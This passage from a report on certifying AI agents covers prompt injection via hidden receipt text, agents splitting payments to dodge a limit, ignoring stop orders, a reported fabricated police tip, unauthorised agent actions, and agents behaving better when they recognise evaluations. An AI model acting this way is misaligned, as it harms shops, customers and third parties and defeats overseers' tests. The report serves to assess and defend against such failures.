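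Scoring calls one by one misses faults that arise only when the calls are combined. Each refund of £150 was a valid call with a valid amount. The practitioner has to compare the whole sequence with the order to see that the agent overpaid.

### Resisting manipulation by hostile input

An agent resists manipulation if it keeps to its operator's instructions when a message, document or web page contains instructions meant to redirect it. The refund agent would fail if it obeyed hidden text in a customer's receipt telling it to approve the claim. Engineers call planting such instructions prompt injection.

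The usual measure is the share of attacks that change what the agent does. It requires a comparison run without the attack, because an agent that approves a claim after an attack might have approved it anyway. Brennan and Cheong recommend the same comparison for social pressure. The tester runs a calm version of a conversation, then one in which the user flatters the agent, expresses distress or disputes a correct answer. The score should depend on whether the agent held its position, since it could stay polite and still give in.

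A fixed set of attacks goes out of date as attackers invent new ones, and a vendor can train an agent to recognise the attacks in a known set. A low attack success rate is therefore stronger evidence that the agent resists the attacks in the set than that it would resist new ones.

This behaviour also needs its own place in an attestation because the federal definition excludes it. The agencies count an action as "uninstructed" only if no adversary directed it, so the results of prompt injection do not count as control incidents. The distinction is reasonable for working out why an agent misbehaved, but a shop that loses £300 needs to know about both kinds of failure. Lebanon24 reports that a specialist at BeyondTrust also argues that the distinction is hard to apply, because investigators usually have the agent's identity, its permissions and a record of its actions, but rarely know its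 intention.

### Handling data properly

Proper data handling means the agent reads, uses, keeps and discloses only the data the task requires, and discloses it only to people entitled to see it. Suppose a customer asks about a parcel and the refund agent replies with the address of someone else with the same name. The agent needed access to orders, so an access review would have found the permission reasonable.

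To measure this, the practitioner can plant invented customer records in the test system and search the agent's replies, tool calls and stored notes for them. The search finds copied data, but not conclusions the agent draws from the data. If the agent treated a customer as a likely fraudster because of an unrelated medical purchase, none of the planted details would appear in its reply.

Credentials are data too. According to Lebanon24, OpenCode, whose hosted service stores users' keys to outside AI providers, told some users in October that their keys had been exposed. The leak affected 1.4% of users, and some reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. Conventional security auditors already look for weaknesses in how a company stores keys, but they are less likely to test whether an agent would repeat a key to someone who asked.

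### Accepting correction, escalation and shutdown

The agent should stop or change what it is doing when an authorised person tells it to, and should pass a case to a person when the rules require it. Suppose an employee notices the refund agent misreading a product recall and orders it to stop. If the agent then refuses new claims but still pays the 40 refunds already in its queue, the shop has only partly regained control.

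The practitioner can measure the time between the stop instruction and the agent's last action, and count the actions in between. For escalation, the practitioner can measure two error rates: the share of claims that the agent should have passed on but didn't, and the share that it passed on needlessly. An agent could score perfectly on the first by sending every claim to an employee.

Isolating a single machine might not stop an agent from acting elsewhere, because agents can work through several tools and connected services, participants in the NIST workshop pointed out, according to ExecutiveGov. They called for more attention to revoking credentials. The Japanese government's AI safety institute, Japan AISI, has added "controllability", meaning containment, and "observability" to its criteria for incident response because existing frameworks don't adequately address uncontrollable behaviour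 or hidden reasons for decisions.

The meaning of a successful shutdown test depends on what stopped the agent. If software cut off the agent's credentials, the test shows that the control works whatever the agent does. If the agent stopped because an employee asked it to, the test shows only that it complied on that occasion, when it may have had no work left to do. In a better test of compliance, the employee would tell the agent to stop when it is one step from finishing a claim.

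### Reporting truthfully what was done

A truthful agent gives its users and operator an accurate account of what it did, what it failed to do and how sure it is. The refund agent would fail if it told a customer "your refund has been paid" after the payment system had rejected it. In a more serious case, one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. The tip went undetected for 72 days, according to TechRadar.

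The practitioner can compare each statement the agent makes about its own actions with a record the agent cannot alter, and report the share that don't match. Mitiga's co-founder recommends using the log of the system that received the action and treating the agent's account as a claim. For the refund agent, this means checking its messages against the payment company's records. Lebanon24 notes that the federal agencies also want operators to record actions that an agent attempted and the software refused. Without that record, an agent could try to exceed its limit 50 times and nothing would appear unusual.

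The mismatch rate covers only what the agent reported. An agent that reports 19 refunds accurately and leaves out the twentieth makes no false statement, so the practitioner has to search for omissions separately. The comparison also can't distinguish deception from error. Asking the agent whether it meant to deceive is unlikely to help, since Brennan and Cheong cite research that found models' descriptions of themselves failed to predict their behaviour.

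### Avoiding harm to third parties

Third parties are people and organisations that neither operate the agent nor use it. They usually have not agreed to anything and may not know that the agent exists. If the refund agent accepted every claim that a parcel had gone missing, the courier might dock the pay of a driver who had delivered all the parcels.

TechRadar counted roughly 30 cases of unauthorised action by agents that four companies disclosed between July and October 2026. About half of these cases reached an outside party, and the victims included Hugging Face and the Australian government's Medicare portal. The article's writer puts the total number of cases above 80 but doesn't explain how he counted them. Doyle (2026) reports in *AI agents taking unsanctioned action during cyber testing* that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also disclosed a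 security incident.

An attestation could report how many outside people or systems the agent affected per thousand tasks, and how long the operator took to tell them. For example, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach, according to TechRadar.

This behaviour is the hardest to measure before release. The practitioner's copy of the shop has no couriers or drivers, and simulated ones could report only the harms that someone thought to simulate. In live use, a person may never connect a loss with the agent that caused it, so a count of complaints will tend to be too low.

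### Behaving acceptably alongside other agents

An agent that follows every rule when it works alone may break some when it gives work to other agents, takes work from them or competes with them. Suppose the shop runs two copies of the refund agent, and both pay £150 on the same order at the same moment. Each payment is within the £200 limit, but together they exceed it. Testing one agent at a time could not reveal that failure.

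The practitioner can compare the rate of breaches when agents run in a group with the rate when the same agents run alone, and can count messages sent outside the approved channels. But a practitioner can test only a small share of the possible groups, because twenty agents form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. The tests would also leave out other companies' agents, which the refund agent might meet in use.

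Customers may soon send their own agents to claim refunds, and the shop will need to decide whether to deal with them. Zhang and Xu (2026) examine this problem for online platforms in *Delegation Rights*. They define a delegation right as an account holder's authority to have an automated proxy use privileges the holder already has. This authority is revocable and limited in scope, and it concerns only how the holder uses the account. The agent acts as the user's representative but does not become the account's owner.

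Zhang and Xu use an economic model to compare three arrangements. If the platform may refuse any agent, users and developers invest too little because the platform can shut them out later. If users may always delegate to an agent, developers invest too little in safety because other people bear some of the harm. Under the third arrangement, "certified delegation", a platform may not refuse an agent that meets verifiable requirements merely because it is automated. The table lists Zhang and Xu's requirements beside the behaviours a practitioner would have to test.

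| Requirement for certified delegation | For a customer's refund-claiming agent | Behaviour to test |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit authorisation | The customer has agreed that it may act on the account | Staying within scope |
| Revocability | The customer can end its access | Accepting shutdown |
| Auditability | Others can check what it did | Truthful reporting |
| Rate-limit compliance | It keeps to the shop's cap on requests | Correct tool use |
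| Data minimisation | It takes only the data that the claim needs | Data handling |
| Risk mitigation | Its provider reduces the danger to the shop and others | Resisting manipulation, avoiding harm to third parties |

These requirements mainly protect the user's control, the platform and outsiders. None covers how well the agent does its user's task, which the customer is left to judge, so an attestation for people choosing an agent would have to add correctness. The model is limited as evidence because its simulations use chosen values to illustrate the argument and don't estimate any real dispute. Its most useful point for attestations is that certification can decide who gets access as well as inform readers. An error in the certificate would then force a platform to admit an unsafe agent or let it exclude a safe one.

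### Differentiation, consistency and drift

A practitioner can also check whether an agent's behaviour matches its specification. Brennan and Cheong propose three properties to assess this. Differentiation means that agents with different specifications behave measurably differently. Consistency means that the intended characteristics persist across kinds of situation. Drift is a departure from the specified profile.

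Seventeen characters shared the same model, tools and memory settings and differed only in their written descriptions. Each had a profile on five seven-point scales, such as collaborative to authoritative and safety to efficiency. Fifteen prompts covered six settings, including problem solving, emotional support and ethical judgement.

Brennan and Cheong compared the advice of a sceptical character and an earnest one about a friend's weak novel and a colleague who took credit for the user's work. The characters sounded very different, but of the 14 pieces of advice Brennan and Cheong listed, eight came from both characters, four from only the sceptical one and two from only the earnest one. Most of the sceptic's additions were precautions that suited its description, such as documenting evidence before going to a manager. Similarly, a "strict" refund agent and a "generous" one could differ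 in tone but pay out the same amounts.

This is early evidence. Each character answered each prompt once, within a single continuous conversation, so chance and earlier answers could explain some of the differences. Brennan and Cheong call the observations illustrative and have since switched to repeated runs in fresh sessions. They report no effect sizes that a practitioner could use to set a threshold.

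Their account of drift is more immediately useful. In a second project, they built six research assistants to search an archive of about 6,900 documents. When the project moved to a new development environment, before any users arrived, an AI assistant in the development software apparently replaced three of the six with three that nobody had specified. A practitioner would need to check that the installed specification is the intended one before testing whether the agent follows it.

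Consistency needs a stated standard too. Brennan and Cheong don't expect identical behaviour everywhere, since a warm agent should treat a grieving user differently from one planning a trip. This is sensible, but it lets a vendor excuse any variation as suitable to the context. To prevent that, the criteria would have to state before testing which differences are acceptable.

### Behaviour that differs between test and use

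The characters in the experiment often recognised that they were being evaluated. The sceptical one described the prompts as a "lightning round" and later speculated that the tester was checking whether its advice changed between scenarios. Brennan and Cheong also cite earlier studies that found that language models can tell evaluations from real use, and that recognising a personality test can shift their answers towards what people approve of.

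Suppose the refund agent breaks a rule at rate p₁ when it takes a conversation for a test and at rate p₂ when it doesn't. If it recognises a share q of the practitioner's trials, the practitioner will observe, on average, a rate of

q·p₁ + (1 − q)·p₂

The agent might recognise 90% of trials as tests and follow the rule in all of them, but break it in 5% of other conversations. The practitioner would then observe a breach rate of 0.5%, or about two breaches in 400 trials. If the agent never mistakes a real customer for a test, the shop would experience a rate of 5%, which is ten times as high. Running more trials wouldn't correct the error, because it would only make the estimate of the 0.5% rate more precise.

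A single error can affect the results for every dimension. Trials of privacy, scope, truthfulness and shutdown all depend on the agent acting the same way with real customers. If it recognises the tests, it may look better on all of them. Nine good results would then provide much less reassurance than nine independent ones, and adding a tenth dimension tested in the same way would not fix this.

An agent can also cause harm by mistaking a real system for a simulation. According to TechRadar, models in Anthropic's evaluations were told that they were in an offline simulation, but some machines had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding with a partner. An agent that behaves well only when it believes its actions are real is unsafe wherever it could make this mistake.

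Evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation is more reliable. For example, the payment software rejects a single refund of £250 whether or not the agent suspects a test. The practitioner can also compare breaches of a requirement in the trials with breaches of the same requirement in the shop's payment records. A large difference would be a reason to distrust the other trial results, including those for behaviours such as truthful reporting, which are harder to check from live records.

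## The six domains of the AIUC-1 standard

AIUC-1 is a certification standard for individual AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up that certifies and insures agents, launched it in July 2025. The standard has six domains: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Each domain is a dimension of behaviour, although some requirements concern the vendor's documents and organisation rather than what the agent does.

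AIUC's *The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launches with $15M* (2025) describes businesses that hesitate to install agents because they don't know which tools to trust or who will be accountable if something goes wrong. They fear harm to customers, lost revenue, trouble with regulators and damage to their reputation. The main intended users are therefore companies like the shop deciding whether to install the refund agent. AIUC doesn't list harm to third parties among these worries.

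### Requirements and the controls beneath them

LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* counts 49 "controls" in the January 2026 version of AIUC-1. Aguardic, a compliance vendor, calls the same 49 items "requirements" and says there were 51 until AIUC merged two of them into others early that year. "Requirements" fits the standard better because each one has its own numbered controls.

Requirement A001, on input data, shows the structure. According to myctrl.tools' *Establish input data policy*, an unofficial copy of the requirement, the vendor must tell customers how it uses their data, whether it trains models on the data, how long it keeps the data and what rights they have. A001 is mandatory, applies to agents of every capability and has a 12-month review cycle. It has three controls:

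| Control | Status | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A written policy on the ownership, use and retention of input data | Core | Terms of service, a privacy policy or a data processing agreement |
| A technical arrangement that enforces the retention periods | Core | A screenshot of an automatic deletion setting, a deletion script or deletion logs |
| A process for people who ask to see, move or delete their data | Supplemental | A data processing agreement or a privacy policy |

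An auditor could check all three without sending the agent a message. The acceptable evidence also varies in strength. A screenshot shows that a deletion setting existed at that moment, while six months of deletion logs can show that it kept working. Neither would show whether the refund agent gives one customer's address to another.

Aguardic points out that this is true of only part of the standard. Vendors can meet some requirements with automated technical controls, and others just by having the right documents and processes. A reader can't tell from a domain's name which kind of evidence it relies on.

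### What each domain covers

arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry on a software quality website, gives a one-line aim for each domain. The table pairs these aims with invented failures of the refund agent.

| Domain | Aim | A failure of the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | The agent keeps data confidential, intact and private | It tells a customer where someone else with the same name lives |
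| Security | The agent resists attack and unauthorised access | It approves a claim because of hidden text in a receipt |
| Safety | Controls and fail-safes prevent unintended and harmful actions | It goes on paying refunds after an employee orders it to stop |
| Reliability | The agent behaves predictably and recovers from errors | It pays twice because the payment service was slow |
| Accountability | Logs, audit trails and human oversight cover all the agent's actions | Nobody can find out who approved a £300 refund |
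| Society | The agent's behaviour fits social norms, ethics and regulation | It treats badly spelled claims as likely fraud |

Data and privacy has seven requirements, all mandatory, according to Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter. Two concern policies on the agent's input data and output, so auditors mostly check documents for these. Others concern the agent's behaviour more directly. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists a requirement to let the agent access only information relevant to its task, given the user's role and the context. Another is to prevent one customer's data from being exposed to another when customers share a system. An auditor can inspect the access settings for both, but a tester would also have to ask the agent for data it should withhold.

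Security has nine requirements, some of them optional, so two certified agents may not have met the same set. Aguardic's list includes third-party red teaming, in which outside testers attack the agent, as well as input filters, detection of hostile input and measures against scraping (the bulk collection of data by automated requests). Red teaming tests behaviour directly. An auditor can confirm from the code that an input filter exists and is switched on, but only an attack shows whether it stops anything.

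The safety domain's aim includes harmful actions that no attacker caused, so it is the natural place for the behaviours that the federal agencies call control incidents, such as exceeding a payment limit without being told to. Testers can examine the agent's conduct by giving it a reason to break the limit, and the fail-safe by triggering it. The agent can fail the first test while the fail-safe passes the second, for example if the agent tries to pay £300 and the software refuses.

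The reliability domain includes a requirement covering how tool calls are authorised, validated and logged (CraftedTrust's *AIUC-1 Q2 2026*). These are controls around the agent, and the refund agent could satisfy them and still split a refund, so behavioural tests are also needed. According to the auditing firm Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services*, testers look for problems including unsafe use of tools and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

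The accountability domain is mainly about records and organisation. CompliancePoint's list for it includes keeping logs, disclosure and transparency. A vendor with accurate logs could meet these requirements even if its agent gives false accounts of its own work, so a good result doesn't show that the agent reports truthfully. If the agent told a customer it had paid a refund when it hadn't, the logs would help an investigator discover this.

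As arc42 defines it, Society is the hardest domain to assess, because two practitioners could easily disagree about whether an agent follows social norms. To support a conclusion under the IAASB's test of reliability, it would need narrower requirements, such as compliance with a named law. The criteria also need to define the boundaries between domains. An agent that obeys hidden text and pays a false claim has failed on security and arguably on safety too. Without a rule for counting such failures, one laboratory might report this one twice and another only once.

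### How a vendor obtains the certificate

Sensiba's auditors begin a certification by defining the agent, reviewing its architecture and agreeing on what evidence the vendor must supply. According to *AIUC-1*, an unofficial wiki at ai-era.pages.dev, AIUC added a questionnaire in early 2026 that determines which requirements apply from the agent's capabilities. Requirement A001 applies to every agent, but a requirement on tool calls would be pointless for an agent that only answers questions.

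*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* observes that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one, which agent to submit, and which tools, data flows and setting to include. The refund agent's vendor could submit a version that looks up orders and drafts replies but can't issue refunds. The certificate would be accurate but give a shop no evidence about how the agent handles refunds. Schellman, another auditing firm, suggests starting with the agents that carry the highest risk, which would include the version that issues refunds.

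Next, the auditor gathers legal, organisational and technical evidence. Auditors review policies as well as the code, configuration and logs of the agent in use, as Sensiba (2026) explained when AIUC granted it full accreditation in November. An auditor who read the refund agent's code could find the gap in its payment check before anyone tested the agent.

AIUC then tests the agent itself with thousands of hostile prompts. Schellman (2026) reports that the scenarios are based on real incidents. A test for the refund agent might have a customer threaten a bad review, claim to be the shop's manager or attach a receipt that contains instructions. According to Sensiba, the vendor fixes the weaknesses found in testing before the agent is certified. This improves the product, but it also means the certificate describes the agent after repairs. A shop would learn more if it also knew what had failed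 in testing, because an agent that passed at the first attempt is different from one whose vendor patched 40 failures.

The auditor compares all the evidence with the requirements, writes the audit report and sends it to AIUC, which issues the certificate. AIUC also wrote the standard, accredits the auditors and sells insurance on certified agents, an arrangement that critics regard as a conflict of interest. To accredit Sensiba, AIUC watched the firm audit Cresta, which makes AI software for customer service.

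The process produces a certificate and a report, and a buyer needs the report to learn what the auditor examined and what exceptions there were. Whether the report counts as an attestation under the accounting standards depends on how the auditor conducted the engagement, since accounting firms can also do other kinds of work.

After certification, AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the auditor returns once a year. The evidence about behaviour is therefore usually no more than about three months old, while the evidence about documents may be nearly a year old. This schedule makes sense because models change faster than policies, though a new model could still go untested for up to three months. *What to Make of AIUC-1* notes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a shop has to ask the vendor how the latest retest went.

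### BlackLine's certification

BlackLine, which sells accounting software, announced its AIUC-1 certification on 18 November 2026. It described itself as the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn one (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). It said the assessment involved nearly 3,000 evaluations and produced no critical findings.

A public reader learns that AIUC tested the product on a substantial scale and was satisfied with it. How much the absence of critical findings shows can be estimated under a generous assumption, that the evaluations were independent and equally likely to reveal a critical failure. If the agent failed at rate p, the chance of seeing no failure in 3,000 evaluations would be

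(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The result would therefore be strong evidence that the critical failure rate in such tests was below one in 1,000. That is reassuring for an agent that does a few hundred tasks a month, but over 100,000 tasks, a rate just under that limit would still mean nearly 100 critical failures.

The assumption is generous because a test of privacy reveals little about payments. If the evaluations were spread evenly over the six domains, each domain would have about 500, and the same calculation would give each a limit of 0.6%. If only 100 evaluations involved moving money, the limit for that behaviour would be about 3%. A company choosing software to handle its accounts would care most about the limit for moving money, which it can't work out from the total.

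An assessment with no critical findings might still have produced dozens of less serious ones, and a finance department might take some of them more seriously than the testers did. For example, an agent that records an invoice in the wrong month causes no security breach, but it could make a company's quarterly accounts wrong. Vendors also fix weaknesses before certification, so a reader would need to know whether the testers found no critical failures at all or found some that were then fixed.

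Comparisons with other vendors are unreliable for a similar reason. According to the ai-era wiki, UiPath, which sells automation software, referred to more than 2,000 "enterprise risk scenarios" in its certification announcement. BlackLine's figure is larger, but one scenario can produce many evaluations if a tester varies the wording or repeats the run, so the figures don't show which company's product underwent more tests.

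A prospective customer should therefore ask BlackLine for the audit report. *What to Make of AIUC-1* advises buyers to identify the agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. They should also ask how many evaluations concerned the work they want the agent to do, and what the less serious findings were.

### The revisions of 2026

AIUC revises the standard every quarter. The 2026 revisions changed the requirements and the evidence for them, but not the six domains.

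| Revision | What changed |
|---|---|
| First quarter | AIUC reduced the requirements from 51 to 49, sorted evidence into legal, technical, operational and third-party categories, and added the questionnaire on capabilities |
| Second quarter (15 April) | AIUC updated or added 14 requirements and 23 controls, with more attention to approved interfaces, verified identities, logged actions and the monitoring of third parties |

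CraftedTrust, which describes the April revision, connects it with MCP, the protocol agents use to connect to tools, and A2A, the protocol they use to communicate with each other. If customers send their own agents to claim refunds, the shop will need to know whether its refund agent checks who it is dealing with. A certificate based on the January version would be weaker evidence of this than one based on the April version, even though both versions list "security" as a domain. The count of 49 also comes from the January version, and the April revision may have added to it.

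Stable domains make it easy to compare certificates from different years, but they can hide such changes. A proposed maturity model for agent security, described in the ai-era wiki, addresses this by tying its Level 5 to certification against the most recent quarterly revision. An attestation that relies on AIUC-1 should name the version, just as it names the agent's model.

Frequent revision also makes trends harder to interpret. Suppose the refund agent fails 2% of the security tests in January and 4% in April. The agent may have become worse, or AIUC may have added harder tests. To find out, AIUC would have to rerun some of the January tests alongside the new ones.

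### The joint offering with the AICPA

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint assurance certification. Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reports their claim that it provides the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes the certification as a combination of a SOC 2 report and AIUC-1.

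In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant examines the controls around a service, such as who can change the software and how the vendor responds to incidents. It doesn't normally cover risks specific to agents. AIUC-1 adds requirements written for agents and tests of what the agent does. The table shows what each would cover for four questions about the refund agent.

| A shop's question | What SOC 2 can contribute | What AIUC-1 can contribute |
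|---|---|---|
| Can a junior employee of the vendor remove the £200 payment check? | Tests of the controls on software changes, over a period in a type 2 report | A review of the code and configuration |
| Does the vendor delete customers' messages on time? | Tests of the deletion control, if the report covers it | Evidence under requirement A001 |
| Does the agent obey instructions hidden in a receipt? | Usually nothing | Hostile prompts |
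| Does the agent split a large refund into small ones? | Usually nothing | Trials, if they include claims above the limit |

Combining AIUC's tests with SOC 2 is most useful where one depends on the other. The tests show how the agent behaved with the payment check in place. Those results would be worth little if anyone at the vendor could remove the check the next day, and SOC 2 can provide evidence that this is unlikely. The tests, in turn, can reveal breaches that a working control let through.

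A SOC 2 report and an AIUC-1 certificate have to cover the same system to be used together. A vendor's SOC 2 report might cover its whole platform, while its AIUC-1 certificate covers one agent on that platform, or an agent that runs partly on another company's servers. The dates also have to match, because a type 2 report covers a period in which the vendor may have replaced the model that AIUC tested.

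The claim to be comprehensive is harder to accept. "Business risk" describes what a company that buys or sells an agent could lose, which leaves out losses to third parties. Even for the shop, the joint certification can't be complete unless its trials include the ways this particular agent could lose the shop money.

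## Other schemes and laws compared by what they cover

A shop that wants evidence about its refund agent could also ask the vendor for a SOC 2 report alone, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an Agent Reliability Profile or one of three new assessments from the British Standards Institution (BSI). They examine different things. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* warns that services in this market are not interchangeable and advises companies to find out what the assessor examines and against which requirements, who does the work, and what others will recognise the certificate for.

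### Organisations, controls and a shared vocabulary

Accredited bodies issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, which cover an organisation's management of AI. An annex to the standard lists 38 controls in nine groups, covering topics such as data, the life cycle of AI systems, effects on people and society, and relations with suppliers. A company may omit controls if it can justify doing so, so two certified vendors may have different controls in place. Hsu and colleagues call the standard the closest existing regime to a certifiable one, but note that it provides no evidence about any particular agent.

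NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) provides vocabulary that other schemes borrow. It names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

The framework is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI, with no metrics or thresholds. Two practitioners could agree that the refund agent should be "valid and reliable" and still disagree about whether getting 95% of decisions right is enough. Hsu and colleagues add that the framework has no concepts for an agent's autonomy, actions or operating domain. Keeping to a £200 limit therefore has no obvious place among the seven characteristics.

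SOC 2 reports cover the controls around a service. Their five categories are security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Processing integrity is closest to the refund agent's work because it concerns whether processing is complete, accurate, timely and authorised. Only security is compulsory, and the vendor chooses which of the others to include, so the report a shop receives may cover security alone or as many as all five categories.

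The AICPA proposed an update to its SOC 2 criteria in October 2026. According to *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026), the draft would combine overlapping criteria, remove some and add points of focus on seven AI topics. These are AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from), disclosure of AI-generated outputs, management of training data, and risks from automated decisions. Comments are open until 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves the criteria, they will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, but accountants may adopt them earlier.

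Under the existing criteria, points of focus illustrate what a good control might address, and an accountant doesn't have to assess each one separately. If the 2027 criteria treat them the same way, a vendor could receive a clean report without anyone testing its agent with a malicious receipt. The point on prompt manipulation would still give the accountant a reason to ask what the vendor does about such receipts.

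The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes security standards for cloud computing and AI, runs a public register called STAR in which providers document their security and privacy controls. The register already accepted ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and in June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that providers with an AIUC-1 certificate could add the AIUC-1 mark to their entries. The mark makes the certificate easier to find but adds no tests. It isn't an independent assessment either, since the Alliance is one of the technical contributors to AIUC-1. The Alliance's own certification work for agents is still in draft, so vendors can't yet treat its criteria as settled.

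### Assessments of a product or a deployment

BSI announced its three assessments on 14 October 2026. They have different objects, and only one of them measures what an AI application produces.

The AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models covers a finished application, including the customer's own data, prompts and safeguards. According to Biometric Update, it can measure whether answers are correct, consistent with the facts and relevant to the context, whether the language is toxic, and how good summaries are. These measures suit chatbots and summarising tools, but the refund agent could score well on all five by explaining the shop's policy correctly and politely, and still pay the customer twice.

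In its AI Risk Management Assessment, BSI examines how well a company identifies and controls the risks of one product. It uses NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard on AI risk management. Successful companies receive a certificate, a technical report and the BSI Mark of Trust. The result depends heavily on which risks the vendor or the assessor thinks of. If neither considers that the agent might split a refund, the vendor's risk management process could be sound and still miss that fault.

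The remaining assessment is for high-risk biometric systems, such as those that identify people remotely or infer their emotions. It follows a procedure in the EU AI Act and is irrelevant to a refund agent.

The Agent Reliability Profile is closer to what the shop needs because it covers a particular deployment. Its four axes (autonomy, operating domain, permitted and prohibited actions, and controls) define the boundary of the claim. The behaviours that testers measure form a separate list. For any agent, Hsu and colleagues would have them measure six things:

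- attempts at prohibited actions
- discipline in using tools
- whether the agent recognises that a request lies outside its domain
- escalation to a person
- completeness of the record of its actions
- whether it reaches a safe state when it can't continue

Testers then add measures of correctness and harm for the particular use. They might count a refund agent's wrong decisions, or check for invented facts in the reports an agent drafts on suspected money laundering.

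Hsu and colleagues also list the conditions under which testers should observe the agent. These include instructions hidden in outside material, conflicting orders, out-of-date data, failed tools, slow handoffs to people and breakdowns in delegation between agents. Their catalogue contains 55 controls in six layers. The institution and its regulators choose which controls to use, and the Profile records which were chosen and whether they are actually running.

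The Profile excludes fairness, explainability, data governance, consumer compliance and the adequacy of cybersecurity, which Hsu and colleagues leave to other frameworks, so a refund agent that rejected more claims from customers with foreign names could still have a good Profile. A shop would also need to check a Profile's level before treating it as evidence about behaviour, because Level 1, the lowest of the three, doesn't involve running the agent.

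### Validation and supervision in banks

Banks have long paid independent reviewers to check their statistical models, such as those that estimate whether a borrower will repay. In October 2026 the accounting firm Kaufman Rossin applied this kind of review to Bretton AI's agents, which check customers' identities and investigate possible money laundering and sanctions breaches. The Paypers reports that the review covered the agents' governance, processing, outputs and conceptual soundness. Within these areas, it lists accuracy and stability, explainability and the traceability of decisions, change management, ongoing monitoring, and model risk governance.

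Only the first two of those five topics concern what the agents produce, while the other three concern how Bretton runs and changes them. Kaufman Rossin also took into account that a person must review the agents' work before any final decision, and praised the combination of language models with fixed rules and human review. How well human review protects a bank depends on how carefully the bank's own staff do it, which a validation at the vendor can't establish.

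The method also fits agents imperfectly. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued the main American guidance, *Model Risk Management*, with two other regulators in April 2026. The guidance defines a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates. Reviewers check whether the theory behind the model is sound and compare its estimates with what later happened. That works for a credit score, but the refund agent's output is a series of actions. A reviewer could compare each refund with the correct amount without learning what the agent does when it reads a malicious receipt.

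The three regulators excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance because the technology is new and changing quickly. A validation such as Bretton's therefore uses a method from guidance that doesn't cover agents and isn't enforceable even where it applies.

On 4 November the OCC published separate material for its examiners. The framework from the OCC (2026) has 16 components:

1. Defined purpose and permitted use
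2. Risk classification
3. Human control and supervision
4. Governance and accountability
5. Extensions to model risk management
6. Data governance
7. Privacy
8. Compliance
9. Third-party and vendor risk
10. Operational resilience
11. Cybersecurity
12. Performance monitoring
13. Testing
14. Documentation and auditability
15. Internal audit and independent challenge
16. Reporting and transparency

Most of these concern the bank's organisation, but National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* also finds specific guidance on agents under the headings, including limits on permissions, defences against prompt injection, and procedures for suspending an agent and reversing harmful actions. The component on permitted use is the most helpful for an attestation. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), a bank may state an agent's boundaries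 in testable terms, and examiners may treat activity outside those boundaries as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable.

Suppose a bank used the refund agent, and it paid a customer the £300 she was owed in two parts. A reviewer who looked only at whether the outcome was accurate would count this as a success, but an examiner could count it as a failure because the agent had no authority to pay that much without approval. The same lawyers give an example of a customer service agent that may answer questions and book appointments but may not issue refunds.

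The OCC also pays closer attention to AI systems whose possible consequences are more serious. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes four tiers, from tools under human control with no exposed customer or financial data (Tier 4) to highly autonomous systems that could affect customers or money (Tier 1). National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* notes that technical sophistication doesn't determine a system's tier. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-following agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

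The OCC says it has created no new expectations and doesn't want banks to use the framework as a compulsory self-assessment. A practitioner could take criteria from it, but would have to turn statements about what a bank "may" do into conditions that an agent can fail.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Articles 9 to 15 of the EU AI Act set out what providers of high-risk systems must do. They cover risk management (Article 9), the data used to train and test the system (10), technical documentation (11), automatic logs (12), information for the organisations that use it (13), human oversight (14), and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (15).

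Several of the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems cover the system's behaviour. Article 9 requires providers to test the system against metrics and thresholds they have defined in advance. Article 14 requires them to design it so that the people overseeing it can override its output and stop it. Article 15 requires the system to resist attempts by outsiders to alter what it does. Because providers choose the test thresholds themselves, two compliant systems may have passed tests of very different difficulty.

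Biometric Update reports that the EU has postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometrics, recruitment and credit decisions. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028. An agent that decides who gets a loan would probably count as high-risk, but one that settles a shop's refund claims probably wouldn't.

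For most uses in Annex III, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. The result is the provider's own declaration, so it isn't an attestation in the sense of an independent conclusion. Outside assessment mainly concerns biometric systems. The assessor reviews the technical documents, the provider's quality management system and, where applicable, the model's capabilities and datasets. BSI runs its biometric assessment as a pilot because it doesn't yet have the official designation needed to issue the formal certificate. The Dutch accreditation council has accredited its competitor DEKRA for the same work, but DEKRA hadn't announced a designation by mid-October either.

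### Audits of frontier developers

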